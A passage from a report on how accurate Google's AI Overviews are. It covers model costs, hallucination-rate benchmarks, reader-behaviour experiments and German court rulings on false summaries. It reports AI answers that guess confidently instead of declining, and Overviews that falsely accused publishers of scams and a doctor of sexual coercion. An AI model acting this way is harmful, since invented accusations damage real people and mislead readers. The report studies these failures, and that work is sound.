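| Hydrogen | 2,000 tokens | 2.4 cents | $16.4 billion |
| Carbon | Almost none | 2.4 cents | $16.4 billion |
| Carbon | 2,000 tokens | 6.4 cents | $43.8 billion |

Google's internal costs are unknown but probably much lower, since it doesn't pay its own retail prices. It offers Hydrogen at half price on some service tiers, so the full price probably includes a good margin. The ratios are more informative than the totals. On these assumptions, the most expensive option costs seven times as much as the cheapest, and adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning to Hydrogen costs as much as switching to Carbon.

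LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026) criticises Hydrogen for using too many tokens when it reasons, so its low price per token may be misleading. The table's figure of 2,000 reasoning tokens may also be too low.

Reasoning also takes time, and the reader sees none of the answer until the reasoning ends. Carbon generates about 57 tokens a second and Neon about 110, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At those speeds, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take about 35 seconds on Carbon and 18 on Neon. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at more than 280 tokens a second, would take about seven seconds.

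Even seven seconds is a long wait for someone who expects a page of links almost at once. The Decoder argues that most people won't wait for a better answer, and cites OpenAI's decision to roll back a system that routed questions between its models. Google advertises Hydrogen's answers as arriving "at the speed of Search", which suggests that the model has little time to reason, but Google does not appear to have published the reasoning setting that Search uses.

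Sending only the hard questions to a better model avoids most of the expense. If one Overview in ten went to Carbon with reasoning and the rest to Hydrogen without it, the average price would be about 1.5 cents. But this works only if the system can tell which questions are hard. If it judges difficulty by how complicated a question sounds, it will send a request to plan a two-week trip to the better model and questions about obscure facts to the fast one. Google got one such fact wrong, the year Bob Marley's home became a museum.

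### What a hallucination rate of 91% means

In December 2025, Gemini 3 Flash had a "hallucination rate" of 91% on a test called AA-Omniscience, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. This means that when the model failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 91% of the time instead of declining. It does not mean that 91% of all its answers were false.

If a model answers 55% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 91%, it gets 41% of all questions wrong (91% of the remaining 45%) and declines 4%. At a rate of 11%, it gets 5% wrong and declines 40%. The table does the same calculation for three models that Artificial Analysis tested in autumn 2026, using the figures above for Carbon and those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

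| Model and date of result | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September | 63% | 51% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | 58% | 11% | 5% | 37% |

Argon appears twice because Artificial Analysis revised the test between the two dates. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, probably without any change in the model, so the 91% for Gemini 3 Flash is not comparable with Carbon's 11%. Argon's 15% in September is a fairer comparison and still a very large improvement.

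A high hallucination rate can also make a good model look bad. A model that answered 95% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100% but be wrong on only 5% of the questions, the same as Carbon.

Another reason the test is a poor guide to Overviews is that models taking it cannot search. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as 3,000 questions that models answer without tools. By coincidence, Overviews answered 91% of Oumi's questions correctly, perhaps with a version of the same Gemini 3 Flash. That figure is compatible with the test result because a model that can read the answer on a web page doesn't need to know it.

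The hallucination rate should matter more when the fetched pages don't contain the answer. Suppose this happens for one question in ten, and the model then knows the answer 55% of the time. A hallucination rate of 91% would make 4.1% of all its answers wrong, while a rate of 11% would make only 0.5% wrong. These numbers are invented, and a model may behave differently when given irrelevant pages than when given none. But they show how a tendency to guess could cause a large share of a 9% error rate.

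### Size, knowledge and guessing

Larger models generally know more, but they don't necessarily guess much less. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that factual recall correlates closely with model size. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, compared with 91% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

The rate changed much more between versions within each tier. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Pro's rate fell by 38 percentage points from version 3 to version 3.1, to about 50%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a rate of 61%, about 31 points below Gemini 3 Flash, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). The new models differed in many ways, so the results don't isolate a cause, but size alone clearly doesn't determine how often a model guesses.

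Caution may reduce the number of correct answers. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly in September and about 8% wrongly, compared with 55% and roughly 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If caution explains the whole difference, Google gave up one right answer for about every three wrong ones it avoided. Many people would accept that trade for medical advice, though perhaps not for a quiz.

### Why training rewards guessing

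Language models first learn from text whose writers seldom wrote "I don't know". Developers then often use a second program, called a reward model, to score the language model's answers, and adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers. TechRadar points out that reward models don't typically score a blank response higher than a confident wrong one.

Tests can create the same incentive. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, and the test counts only correct answers, the model scores ten points on average by guessing and zero by declining to answer. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing scores −80 on average, so the model does better by declining. With that penalty, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

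Artificial Analysis deducts points for wrong answers in its main AA-Omniscience score. Its overall Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. A company that wants to rank high in the index therefore has a reason to train its models to decline to answer when they don't know. It may have less reason if its customers prefer a fluent answer to an admission of ignorance.

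TechRadar noted in December 2025 that OpenAI had begun teaching its models to recognise what they don't know. Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra still had a rate of 50% on the revised test, while Google's Argon and Carbon had the lowest rates of any models. But Google offers those two in AI Mode only to subscribers, so their rates do not describe the answers most people get.

### Did Gemini 3 make Overviews more accurate?

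The new model may have caused the rise from 85% to 91% in Oumi's test, as is often assumed, but Oumi compared results from two dates without isolating the model's effect. Between October and February the web changed, and Google could also have changed the ranking, the number of background searches, the length of the extracts or the instructions to the model. Any of these could have made the answers better or worse.

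When Google introduced the Hydrogen model in November 2026, it also improved the way Search gathers information, according to *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026). Search now draws on a wider range of websites. If accuracy has risen since then, a before-and-after test could not show whether the new model or the wider range of websites was responsible.

A controlled test would save the pages Google finds for each question and give the same text to a small and a large model, running each with low and high reasoning. Any differences in accuracy would then come from the model or its reasoning. At the prices above, running Hydrogen and Carbon on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions would cost about $500, plus the cost of grading. Even with the public models, the test would show whether tier and reasoning matter much for this kind of task.

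### The nearest controlled comparisons

No published study appears to have run that test, and the available comparisons are all incomplete. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's FACTS test, which suggests that a better model helps even when it can search, but the two models are different generations of the same tier.

Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, when it had tools. Google's results, as reported by The Decoder, were 33.7% for the model alone and 43.5% with search and the ability to run code. The model had both tools at once, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from search.

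The most relevant result on reasoning comes from GDP.pdf, a test of 100 tasks that each require an answer based on a long document. Models attempt each task five times, and an answer passes only if it meets every item in a rubric. In the results Artificial Analysis published for Neon, scores were lower with more reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Tasks passed on GDP.pdf |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | High | 33.4% |
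| Gemini 4 Neon | Extra high | 28.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 28.4% |

Neon did worse when it reasoned more, and it beat the more expensive Carbon at the same reasoning setting. Longer reasoning may make a model follow the document less closely, although with only 100 tasks some of the gap could be luck. The documents are also much longer than search extracts, and Artificial Analysis treats the test partly as one of visual reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about Overviews, but they are a good reason not to assume that more reasoning always makes an answer more faithful to its source.

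Across the Intelligence Index, which consists largely of coding, science and office work, extra reasoning did raise Neon's score slightly, from 60 at the high setting to 61 at the extra-high one. It also raised the cost per task by at least two thirds, to $6.44. These tasks take many minutes, so the results are weak evidence about one-paragraph answers, but they suggest that the benefit of reasoning can level off while the cost keeps rising.

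No direct comparison of Overviews and AI Mode appears to have measured their accuracy on the same questions. Such a comparison would be more useful to readers, who can now switch between the two with a tap. Haas and colleagues reported near-perfect results for models with search tools, but those results don't show whether a larger model, more reasoning or repeated searching was responsible.

### Slower answers, fewer answers or more errors

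Google can try to reduce errors by spending more time and money on each answer, or by showing fewer answers. Otherwise, it has to accept the errors its fast model makes.

A search engine loses less than a chatbot by declining to answer, because it can still give the reader links. Google's AI Mode already shows web links instead when the system lacks enough confidence in the quality of an answer. AI Overviews have a similar rule, but Agnoli and colleagues got an Overview for nearly every health question, so the threshold can't be very strict for that subject.

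The value of a stricter threshold depends on how well the system can tell which answers are doubtful. Suppose 90 of 1,000 Overviews are wrong, and Google withholds the 100 in which it has least confidence, including half of the wrong ones. The remaining 900 would contain 45 errors, so the error rate would fall from 9% to 5%, but Google would also have withheld 55 correct answers.

Those 55 answers may be worth more than avoiding the 45 mistakes when the question is about a wrestler's career, but probably not when it is about the dose of a medicine. A reader who gets only links can still open a page from the NHS. Google could set a different threshold for each subject, and it says it already applies tighter rules to health. But it also wants people to use the feature, and when it withholds a summary, its AI appears to have done nothing for that search.

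## Do readers notice and check the errors?

Few readers open the pages that an AI Overview cites, and in experiments many people accept a wrong summary and remain no less sure of their answer. General warnings seem to make little difference. It is still unclear whether Overviews leave people worse informed overall, because no published study appears to have compared what people know after weeks of searching with and without them.

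### Clicks with and without an Overview

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each person installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them, chosen at random. It hid every Overview for another 374 and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

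About 42% of the searches triggered an Overview.

| | Overviews left in place | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| *Searches that triggered an Overview* | | |
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| *Searches that did not* | | |
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

The two groups behaved alike when there was no Overview to hide, so the Overviews almost certainly caused the difference in the other searches. Overviews reduced clicks by 38% and made searches 33% more likely to end without a click. The June revision of the paper gives these figures as 39.8% and 34.5%, according to PPC Land.

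Of every 100 searches with an Overview, 72 ended without a visit to another site. About 54 of those would have done so without the Overview, so it accounts for only about 18.

Hiding the Overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search when it was at the top of the page, as it was more than 80% of the time, but made no difference when it was lower down. Google chooses the position, though, so the two kinds of search may differ in other ways.

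People in both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visitors from websites without measurably improving search. But people can be satisfied with a wrong answer, and the experiment did not test whether anyone's answers were right.

A third group of 295 people had to use AI Mode for every search. Many of them dropped out or installed another extension to get around it, and those who stayed gave ratings of only about 3.

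### How often readers open a source

Readers click the links inside a summary much less often than ordinary results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 US adults for March 2025. Of their 68,879 different searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked a link in it on 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. On pages without one, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

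Pew's study was observational, so some of the gap could come from the kinds of question that trigger summaries. However, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) still found differences in result clicks and ended sessions after adjusting for the length and form of the query and for differences between people.

Pew's 1% figure may be too low. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, and it identified which searches had summaries by repeating them in April, when the results pages may have changed. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with an Overview, people clicked a link inside the Overview about three times per 100 such searches.

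If 90 of 1,000 Overviews are wrong, as in Oumi's test, and readers open a source equally often whether the answer is right or wrong, they would open one for only one to three of the 90. Even then, they might not be able to check the answer. None of the three pages linked from the Overview about Bob Marley's museum could have settled the date.

### Spotting a wrong summary

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, because a reader can also compare the Overview with the extracts below it without clicking. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether people notice a mistake in *Can You Tell Me?* They gave 261 people a search page and one of three yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps low back pain. According to the medical review the researchers used as their answer key, it does not.

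One group saw only ordinary search results. A second group also saw an Overview from Gemini, which the researchers had told to answer the question wrongly. A third group saw the wrong Overview and a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but would not answer the question.

| | Ordinary results (88 people) | Wrong Overview (81) | Wrong Overview and chatbot (92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
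| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong Overview lowered the share of correct answers by 23 percentage points, yet people who saw it were about as confident as those who saw only ordinary results. The chatbot may have helped a little, but the groups were too small to be sure. People spent about three minutes talking to it and then opened fewer pages.

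Across all three groups, people who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. That doesn't prove that opening a result helps, because careful people may both click more and answer better.

People did not believe every wrong Overview, either. Asked whether melatonin helps with jet lag, which it does, 89.4% answered correctly, although about two thirds of the people in the study were in groups with a wrong Overview. Among the search results that gave a clear answer, "yes" was about twice as common as "no", and people strongly preferred to click on the "yes" results. These tendencies probably protected them from an Overview that wrongly answered "no". They would have had the opposite effect on the other two questions, where the correct answer was "no" and only 41.7% and 32.6% of people gave it.

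*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) found the same combination of error and confidence outside search, in an experiment where people could use an AI assistant to answer questions about a video. When the assistant gave false but plausible answers about a long video, 51.3% of participants accepted them without checking the video. Participants' confidence averaged 4.5 out of 5 and barely changed between conditions.

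### Links, highlighting and trust

Links seem to make an answer slightly more credible even when they don't work. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults the answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions, mostly about public policy. They varied the presentation but not the wording. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings to measure trust.

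| Change in presentation | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Adding links to sources | +0.09 |
| Making one of the links broken or irrelevant | −0.02, no clear effect |
| Adding coloured highlighting that marks doubtful statements (average of two versions, one of which also marked well-supported statements) | −0.16 |
| Difference between the two versions: marking only doubtful statements, compared with marking both kinds | −0.34 |
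| Adding Google's explanation of how the feature works and its limits | −0.01, no clear effect |

Links did raise readers' ratings, but only by as much as if one reader in eleven had added a point. The result for bad links is also often overstated, because Li and Aral spoiled only one link in an answer, so people who tried another would have found nothing wrong. Still, people did not spend noticeably more time on the answers with a bad link, which suggests that few of them spotted it.

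People trusted the same text slightly less when they believed AI had written it, but that difference disappeared in a stricter statistical test. They were clearly less willing to share it with a friend. The experiment took place in spring 2024, before AI Overviews launched, and people may have become more or less trusting since.

### Shifts in opinion

A summary can also change what people think about an issue. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had no summary, and others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms.

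Summaries of benefits and summaries of harms both moved attitudes in the expected direction, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, about 60% of the people who saw a summary of benefits would be more favourable than the average person who saw none. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do (by 0.21 standard deviations) and which policies they supported (by 0.23). The effects of summaries of benefits on these two outcomes were too small to distinguish from chance.

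Placing a summary of harms at the top of the page instead of the middle moved attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations. Position had no clear effect for summaries of benefits.

These summaries were one-sided but not necessarily false, and it can be reasonable to change one's mind after reading new information. The experiment therefore shows that people take in what they read in a summary, which is a problem only when the summary is wrong or misleading. It does not show how long the effect lasts.

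### The warning label

Google's main safeguard for readers is a written warning, but many people who ask health questions probably never see it. In February 2026 the Guardian found that the first part of a health Overview had no disclaimer (the article was republished in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). The disclaimer appeared in smaller, lighter type at the very end, which readers could see only after pressing "Show more". It stated that the answer was for information only, that readers should consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and that AI responses may include mistakes. Google did not deny that the disclaimer was missing from the first part.

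Google does not appear to have published how many people press "Show more". *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Frommholz, 2026), a study of only 30 people using a social science search engine, found that they rarely expanded the summaries. If Google's users behave similarly, most of them miss the warning.

Moving the disclaimer to the top might not help much. In Li and Aral's study, Google's own explanation of the feature had no effect on average trust, and it made people without a college degree more willing to share the answers. That explanation is an imperfect stand-in for a warning, though, because it described the feature's advantages as well as its limits. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, argues in remarks published by MIT News that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust", but the experiments give little support for this.

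*The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested actual disclaimers and found that they did not substantially reduce trust in AI answers. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one thought it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. People who were used to AI products seemed to skip warnings at the top of the page, as they skip banner ads.

A general warning can't help readers tell a good answer from a bad one, because it is the same on both. Highlighting doubtful statements at least shows readers what to check, and it had the largest effect on trust in Li and Aral's experiment. But they measured trust in the whole answer, not whether people rejected the false statements and kept the true ones. A warning that made readers equally suspicious of everything would lead them to reject many correct answers for each mistake it prevented.

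### Are readers better or worse informed?

Someone who doesn't click may not care much about the answer. A person who wants to know which film an actor was in can tolerate a mistake, and checking would take more effort than it is worth. Others read the summary without believing it. In an Annenberg survey, 55% of respondents considered AI Overviews on health somewhat reliable and only 8% very reliable, according to EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*.

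Ordinary search results mislead people too. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, a third of those who saw only links got the medical question wrong. A correct Overview might have helped many of them, but the researchers tested only wrong ones, so the experiment didn't measure that benefit.

A wrong Overview lowered the share of correct answers by 23 points. If 9% of Overviews are wrong, the average loss is about two points, and each correct Overview would need to raise the share by a little over two points to make up for it. If a quarter were wrong, each correct one would need to raise it by nearly eight points. The smaller gain seems easy to achieve, but this calculation gives equal weight to a mistake about a medicine and one about a film.

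A study of fact-checking gives some reason to doubt that readers catch errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a test in which people used an AI assistant to help them judge whether statements were true. The assistant's verdicts helped when they were right but misled people when they were wrong, and overall accuracy did not improve. Showing people only the evidence the assistant had found, without its verdict, helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The test covered cases in which the assistant had low confidence, so its verdicts were probably wrong more often than a typical Overview is.

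A better test would repeat Agarwal and Sen's experiment, then ask participants factual questions about what they had searched for and how sure they were of their answers. In the original experiment, participants made about 98 searches each in two weeks. With an Overview on 42% of those searches and an error rate of 9%, each person with Overviews left in place would have seen about four wrong ones, or some 1,500 across the group. That should be enough to compare the harm from wrong answers with the benefit of right ones. Researchers would still have to judge how serious each error was, since a few wrong drug doses could outweigh hundreds of correct film titles.

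## Is a summary the company's own statement? The German rulings

In May 2026 a court in Munich held that a false AI Overview was Google's own statement and that Google was directly liable for it. Four days later, in a trademark dispute, a court in Berlin described the same feature as merely a new format for search results. A third court, in Aachen, agreed with the Munich court in September. All three decisions were first-instance rulings in fast-track proceedings, and Google has said it will appeal against the Munich decision, so the question is still open in Germany.

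German courts have ruled on Google's summaries at least four times.

| Court | Date | Product | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 10 September 2025 | AI Overview | Competition | Refused |
| Munich I | 28 May 2026 | AI Overview | Reputation of companies | Mostly granted |
| Berlin II | 1 June 2026 | AI Overview and AI Mode | Trademarks and competition | Refused |
| Aachen | 24 September 2026 | AI Mode | Reputation of a person | Granted |

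### The rule for ordinary search results

In Germany, people can demand that someone stop spreading false statements that damage their reputation, even if the person spreading them is not at fault. The courts distinguish between those who make such a statement and those who only help to spread it. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that a search engine listing other people's pages belongs to the second group. It is liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation.

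Suppose a blogger falsely writes that a baker in Ulm uses spoiled flour. The blogger is directly liable, meaning liable from the moment of publication. Google may list the post until the baker complains, and even then it has to act only if the violation is clear at first glance. A court ruling against the blogger would probably make it clear. If Google has only the baker's word against the blogger's, it can usually keep the link.

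The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied this notice-based liability to search engines in 2018. It reasoned that nobody could find anything online without search engines, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten their existence. A search company also has no contact with the people who write the pages, so it can rarely investigate a complaint itself.

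An exception applies to a company that adopts someone else's content as its own. The test is whether a reasonable average user would think the company had taken responsibility for the content, and the Federal Court advised restraint in assuming this. In a 2013 case, it had held that autocomplete suggestions are a search company's own content because the company's program forms the word combinations. Even there, the company normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

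### Two publishers and someone else's scam

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house that sells its books and magazines through the online shop Verlagshaus24, and GeraMond, a company belonging to it that publishes mainly on technology and history. According to the full judgment (LG München I, 2026), when people typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). On 20 January 2026 this search produced an Overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to other companies and to subscription traps, in which people unknowingly sign up for something they have to pay for. It also listed the typical features of the supposed scam and gave advice on what to do about it.

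Another search six days later produced a similar text, which also claimed that the publisher billed people for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that had never taken place. Both Overviews cited an article in which a law firm warned about a different company. The article did not mention the publishers. Google's system had merged separate businesses, as in the example of the two roofing firms.

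On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter, with a copy by e-mail. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that e-mail address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

Later versions of the Overviews expressly warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm that web pages mentioned in a similar context. Google attributed the change to machine learning, and the judgment does not establish whether the complaint contributed to it.

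### Google's defences

Google argued that it had only shown information from other people's pages, so it could face only notice-based liability. The court disagreed because the Overview contained an evaluation of the search results in its own words and under its own headings, from the opening "Yes" to the closing advice. Above all, it included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other companies. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

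The court also found that the reasons for the 2018 rule do not apply to Overviews. It reasoned that people can find their way around the internet with links alone, and that Google, though it can't check every page on the web, can compare its own text with the few pages behind it. Such a comparison seems realistic, since Xu and colleagues had an ordinary language model do it. It can miss a confusion between two similar names, but here the cited article did not name the publishers.

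The autocomplete ruling did not help Google either, because a suggested search term is at most a question, whereas the Overview gave an answer. Google also said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the court noted that Google had offered no evidence for this.

Google also argued that sensible readers know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a statement does not become lawful because further research could disprove it. German courts already hold newspaper publishers liable for a front-page headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects the impression, because many people read only the front page. The court likewise saw the Overview as a complete answer, with no sign that it might be unreliable. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.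 The experiments on reader behaviour support the court here, since few people open the cited pages.

Google also submitted reviews by unhappy customers, some of whom said they had paid for subscriptions and received nothing. The court did not accept anonymous reviews as proof. None of the reviews described people being tricked into a subscription or connected the publishers with the other firms. Google had to show that claims as damaging as failing to deliver paid content were probably true, and it could not.

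Finally, Google pointed out that the disputed text no longer appeared. The court held that this was not enough, because Google could not rule out that its system would generate the same text again. German courts normally expect a written promise to pay a penalty for any repetition, and Google had not given one.

### How much depended on the complaint?

The Munich court concluded that Google is directly liable. It follows that Google is liable for every false Overview from the moment it appears, and the ruling is often described that way. But the case did not test this, because the publishers had complained before they went to court.

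The judges wrote that one might consider requiring Google to check a statement only after a complaint. They didn't have to decide this, since Google had received two complaints and still not compared the text with its sources. But they clearly rejected the second half of the old rule, that the violation must be obvious. Google had argued that it could not know whether the publishers had links to the other firms, and that the complaint did not explain why the remaining claims were false. The court said Google could have found the problem by reading the pages its Overview cited.

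The court had another reason for dropping that requirement. In the baker example, the baker can sue the blogger. But when an Overview makes a claim that appears on none of its source pages, the owners of those pages have done nothing wrong. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a person harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have nobody to sue. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists this as one of the three arguments on which the judgment rests. It is probably the hardest for Google to answer on appeal, because it does not depend on how readers perceive an Overview.

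Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by a German law firm, suggests that the duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search companies than whose statement an Overview is. That seems right for injunctions, which ban future repetition and usually follow a complaint anyway. The difference between direct and notice-based liability would matter more in a claim for damages, for example if a publisher lost customers in the weeks before it discovered the Overview. German law normally requires fault for such a claim, and neither the Munich court nor the Aachen court had to decide when Google is at fault.

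### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation from 2022, protects online services from liability for what other people post or send through them. A hosting service, such as a video site, is not liable for illegal material its users upload if it doesn't know about the material or removes it promptly after finding out.

The Munich court refused Google this protection because it found that the Overview was Google's own content, so Google was doing more than storing material for others. A higher court that saw the Overview as other people's content would have to reconsider whether the protection applies.

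Even then, Google might face an injunction. The Act expressly lets national courts order a service to end or prevent a violation, and the Munich judges pointed out that this covers claims like the publishers'. In practice, the protection is most useful against claims for damages.

The court also found that the EU's AI Act did not replace the publishers' claims. At most, the Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any other remedies they have.

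### Opinions that nobody holds

Some of the Overview's sentences legally counted as opinions. Calling a publisher's practices "dubious", for example, is partly a judgment, unlike the factual claim that it bills people for phone calls that never took place. German courts strongly protect opinions, even harsh and unreasonable ones, and Google could invoke freedom of expression despite being a foreign company.

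The court still banned the opinion. It reasoned that an algorithm had produced the text, so the sentence did not express anyone's conviction, and that Google offered AI answers mainly as a business activity and only secondarily as a contribution to public debate. The opinion also rested on a false claim, the supposed connection with the other companies, and such an opinion deserves less protection even when a person holds it.

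It is unclear how much weight a court would give the first reason alone. Suppose an Overview correctly reports that a restaurant failed two hygiene inspections and adds that it is "best avoided". No person at Google holds that opinion, but the facts behind it are true, and the Munich ruling does not settle whether the restaurant could have the statement banned.

### What the injunction settles

The court rejected some of the publishers' requests. They wanted to ban the claim that they worked with a certain debt collection firm, but many respectable companies use debt collectors, so the court did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it. They also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither Overview contained that sentence,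 and the court could not ban an opinion that readers might have formed themselves.

Google had to pay 80% of the court fees and the publishers 10% each. Google must not repeat the banned statements in the form they took in the two Overviews. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, as a last resort, detention of Google's managers. Google asked the court to limit the ban to Germany, but the court refused because other EU countries recognise such judgments.

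An interim injunction is a provisional ban that a court can issue on less evidence than a full trial would require. In this case, a sworn statement was enough to show that the publishers had no connection with the other firms. The judgment awards no damages, does not bind other courts, and could be overturned after a full trial.

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal. No appeal decision appears to have been published since, and *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology regulation database, lists the injunction as in force. Appeals against interim injunctions end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could hear this dispute only if the parties also went through a full trial.

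### The perfume case in Berlin

The claimant in Berlin, a company in a perfume group, objected to Google's answers about "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate expensive ones. When someone asked for scent twins of one of the company's brands, the AI Overview and AI Mode listed imitations and linked to shops that sold them. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise the imitations.

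The court rejected the application in LG Berlin II (2026). Under EU trademark law, a company uses a trademark only if it controls that use and the mark is part of its own commercial communication, promoting its own activity, goods or services. Google does not sell perfume, and the court found that a reasonably attentive user would recognise the answer as a summary of other people's pages and would not connect Google's search service with the imitations. The court reached the same conclusion even when Google showed paid advertisements for imitations directly above the Overview. The EU's Court of Justice had already decided in 2010 that a search engine does not use a trademark merely because advertisers pay to appear when people search for it.

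The claim under competition law failed because a perfume maker and a search engine are not competitors. Google had no contracts with the shops for these mentions and earned nothing from the links in the summaries. The court regarded any resulting increase in the shops' perfume sales as a side effect.

### Do Munich and Berlin conflict?

The two results are compatible. A company can be responsible for a sentence without using the trademarks in it. For example, a newspaper that compares perfumes is responsible for its article but doesn't sell the perfumes. The perfume company also did not argue that Google had wrongly ignored a complaint, so the Berlin court had no reason to consider notice-based liability.

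*KI Flash* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, SKW Schwarz, notes that the facts of the cases also differed. The lists of imitations largely matched the search results, whereas the Munich Overview contained accusations that none of its sources had made. The firm concludes that the rulings do not necessarily contradict each other, and that a company is more likely to be liable the further its text goes beyond the sources.

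But the reasoning does conflict. The Berlin judges could have decided the case solely on the ground that Google sells no perfume. They also found that Google does not adopt the content of its summaries, that users do not expect Google to create its own content, and that Google has no decisive influence on what the answer contains. The Munich judges had found almost the opposite on each point.

The difference would matter if an Overview accurately repeated a lie. Suppose Google's system finds the blog post about the baker in Ulm and writes, with a link, that the baker uses spoiled flour. On the Berlin view, this is the blogger's content in a new format, and Google would have to act only after notice. The strongest argument against Google in the Munich case, that no source had made the claim, would not apply here. But the Munich court also held Google responsible for claims that may have come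 from customer reviews, because Google had reworded them. On that reasoning, Google would probably be directly liable to the baker.

Grünecker sees a real difference between the courts and considers Berlin's view closer to how AI search works. In support, the firm cites an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which focuses on transparency and managing risks and does not treat AI companies as having written everything their models produce. The code is weak support because it is not binding and was not written to decide who is liable for a false accusation.

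The Berlin court's account of the technology is also incomplete, because it assumed that an answer's content depends only on which published information fits the query. That assumption was good enough for a list of perfumes whose accuracy was not the issue. But Overviews regularly contain claims that their cited pages do not support, and in those cases at least, Google's system has added content of its own.

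### The doctor in Aachen

The first known court to follow Munich dealt with a much more serious accusation. A doctor had headed a department at a university hospital until the summer of 2026. On 28 August a colleague told him what AI Mode wrote when someone searched for his name with "Freistellung" (release from one's duties). According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), the answer stated that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and accepted a six-figure settlement.

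None of it was true of him. The events concerned another former senior employee of the same hospital, and the newspaper articles that AI Mode cited did not contain the doctor's name.

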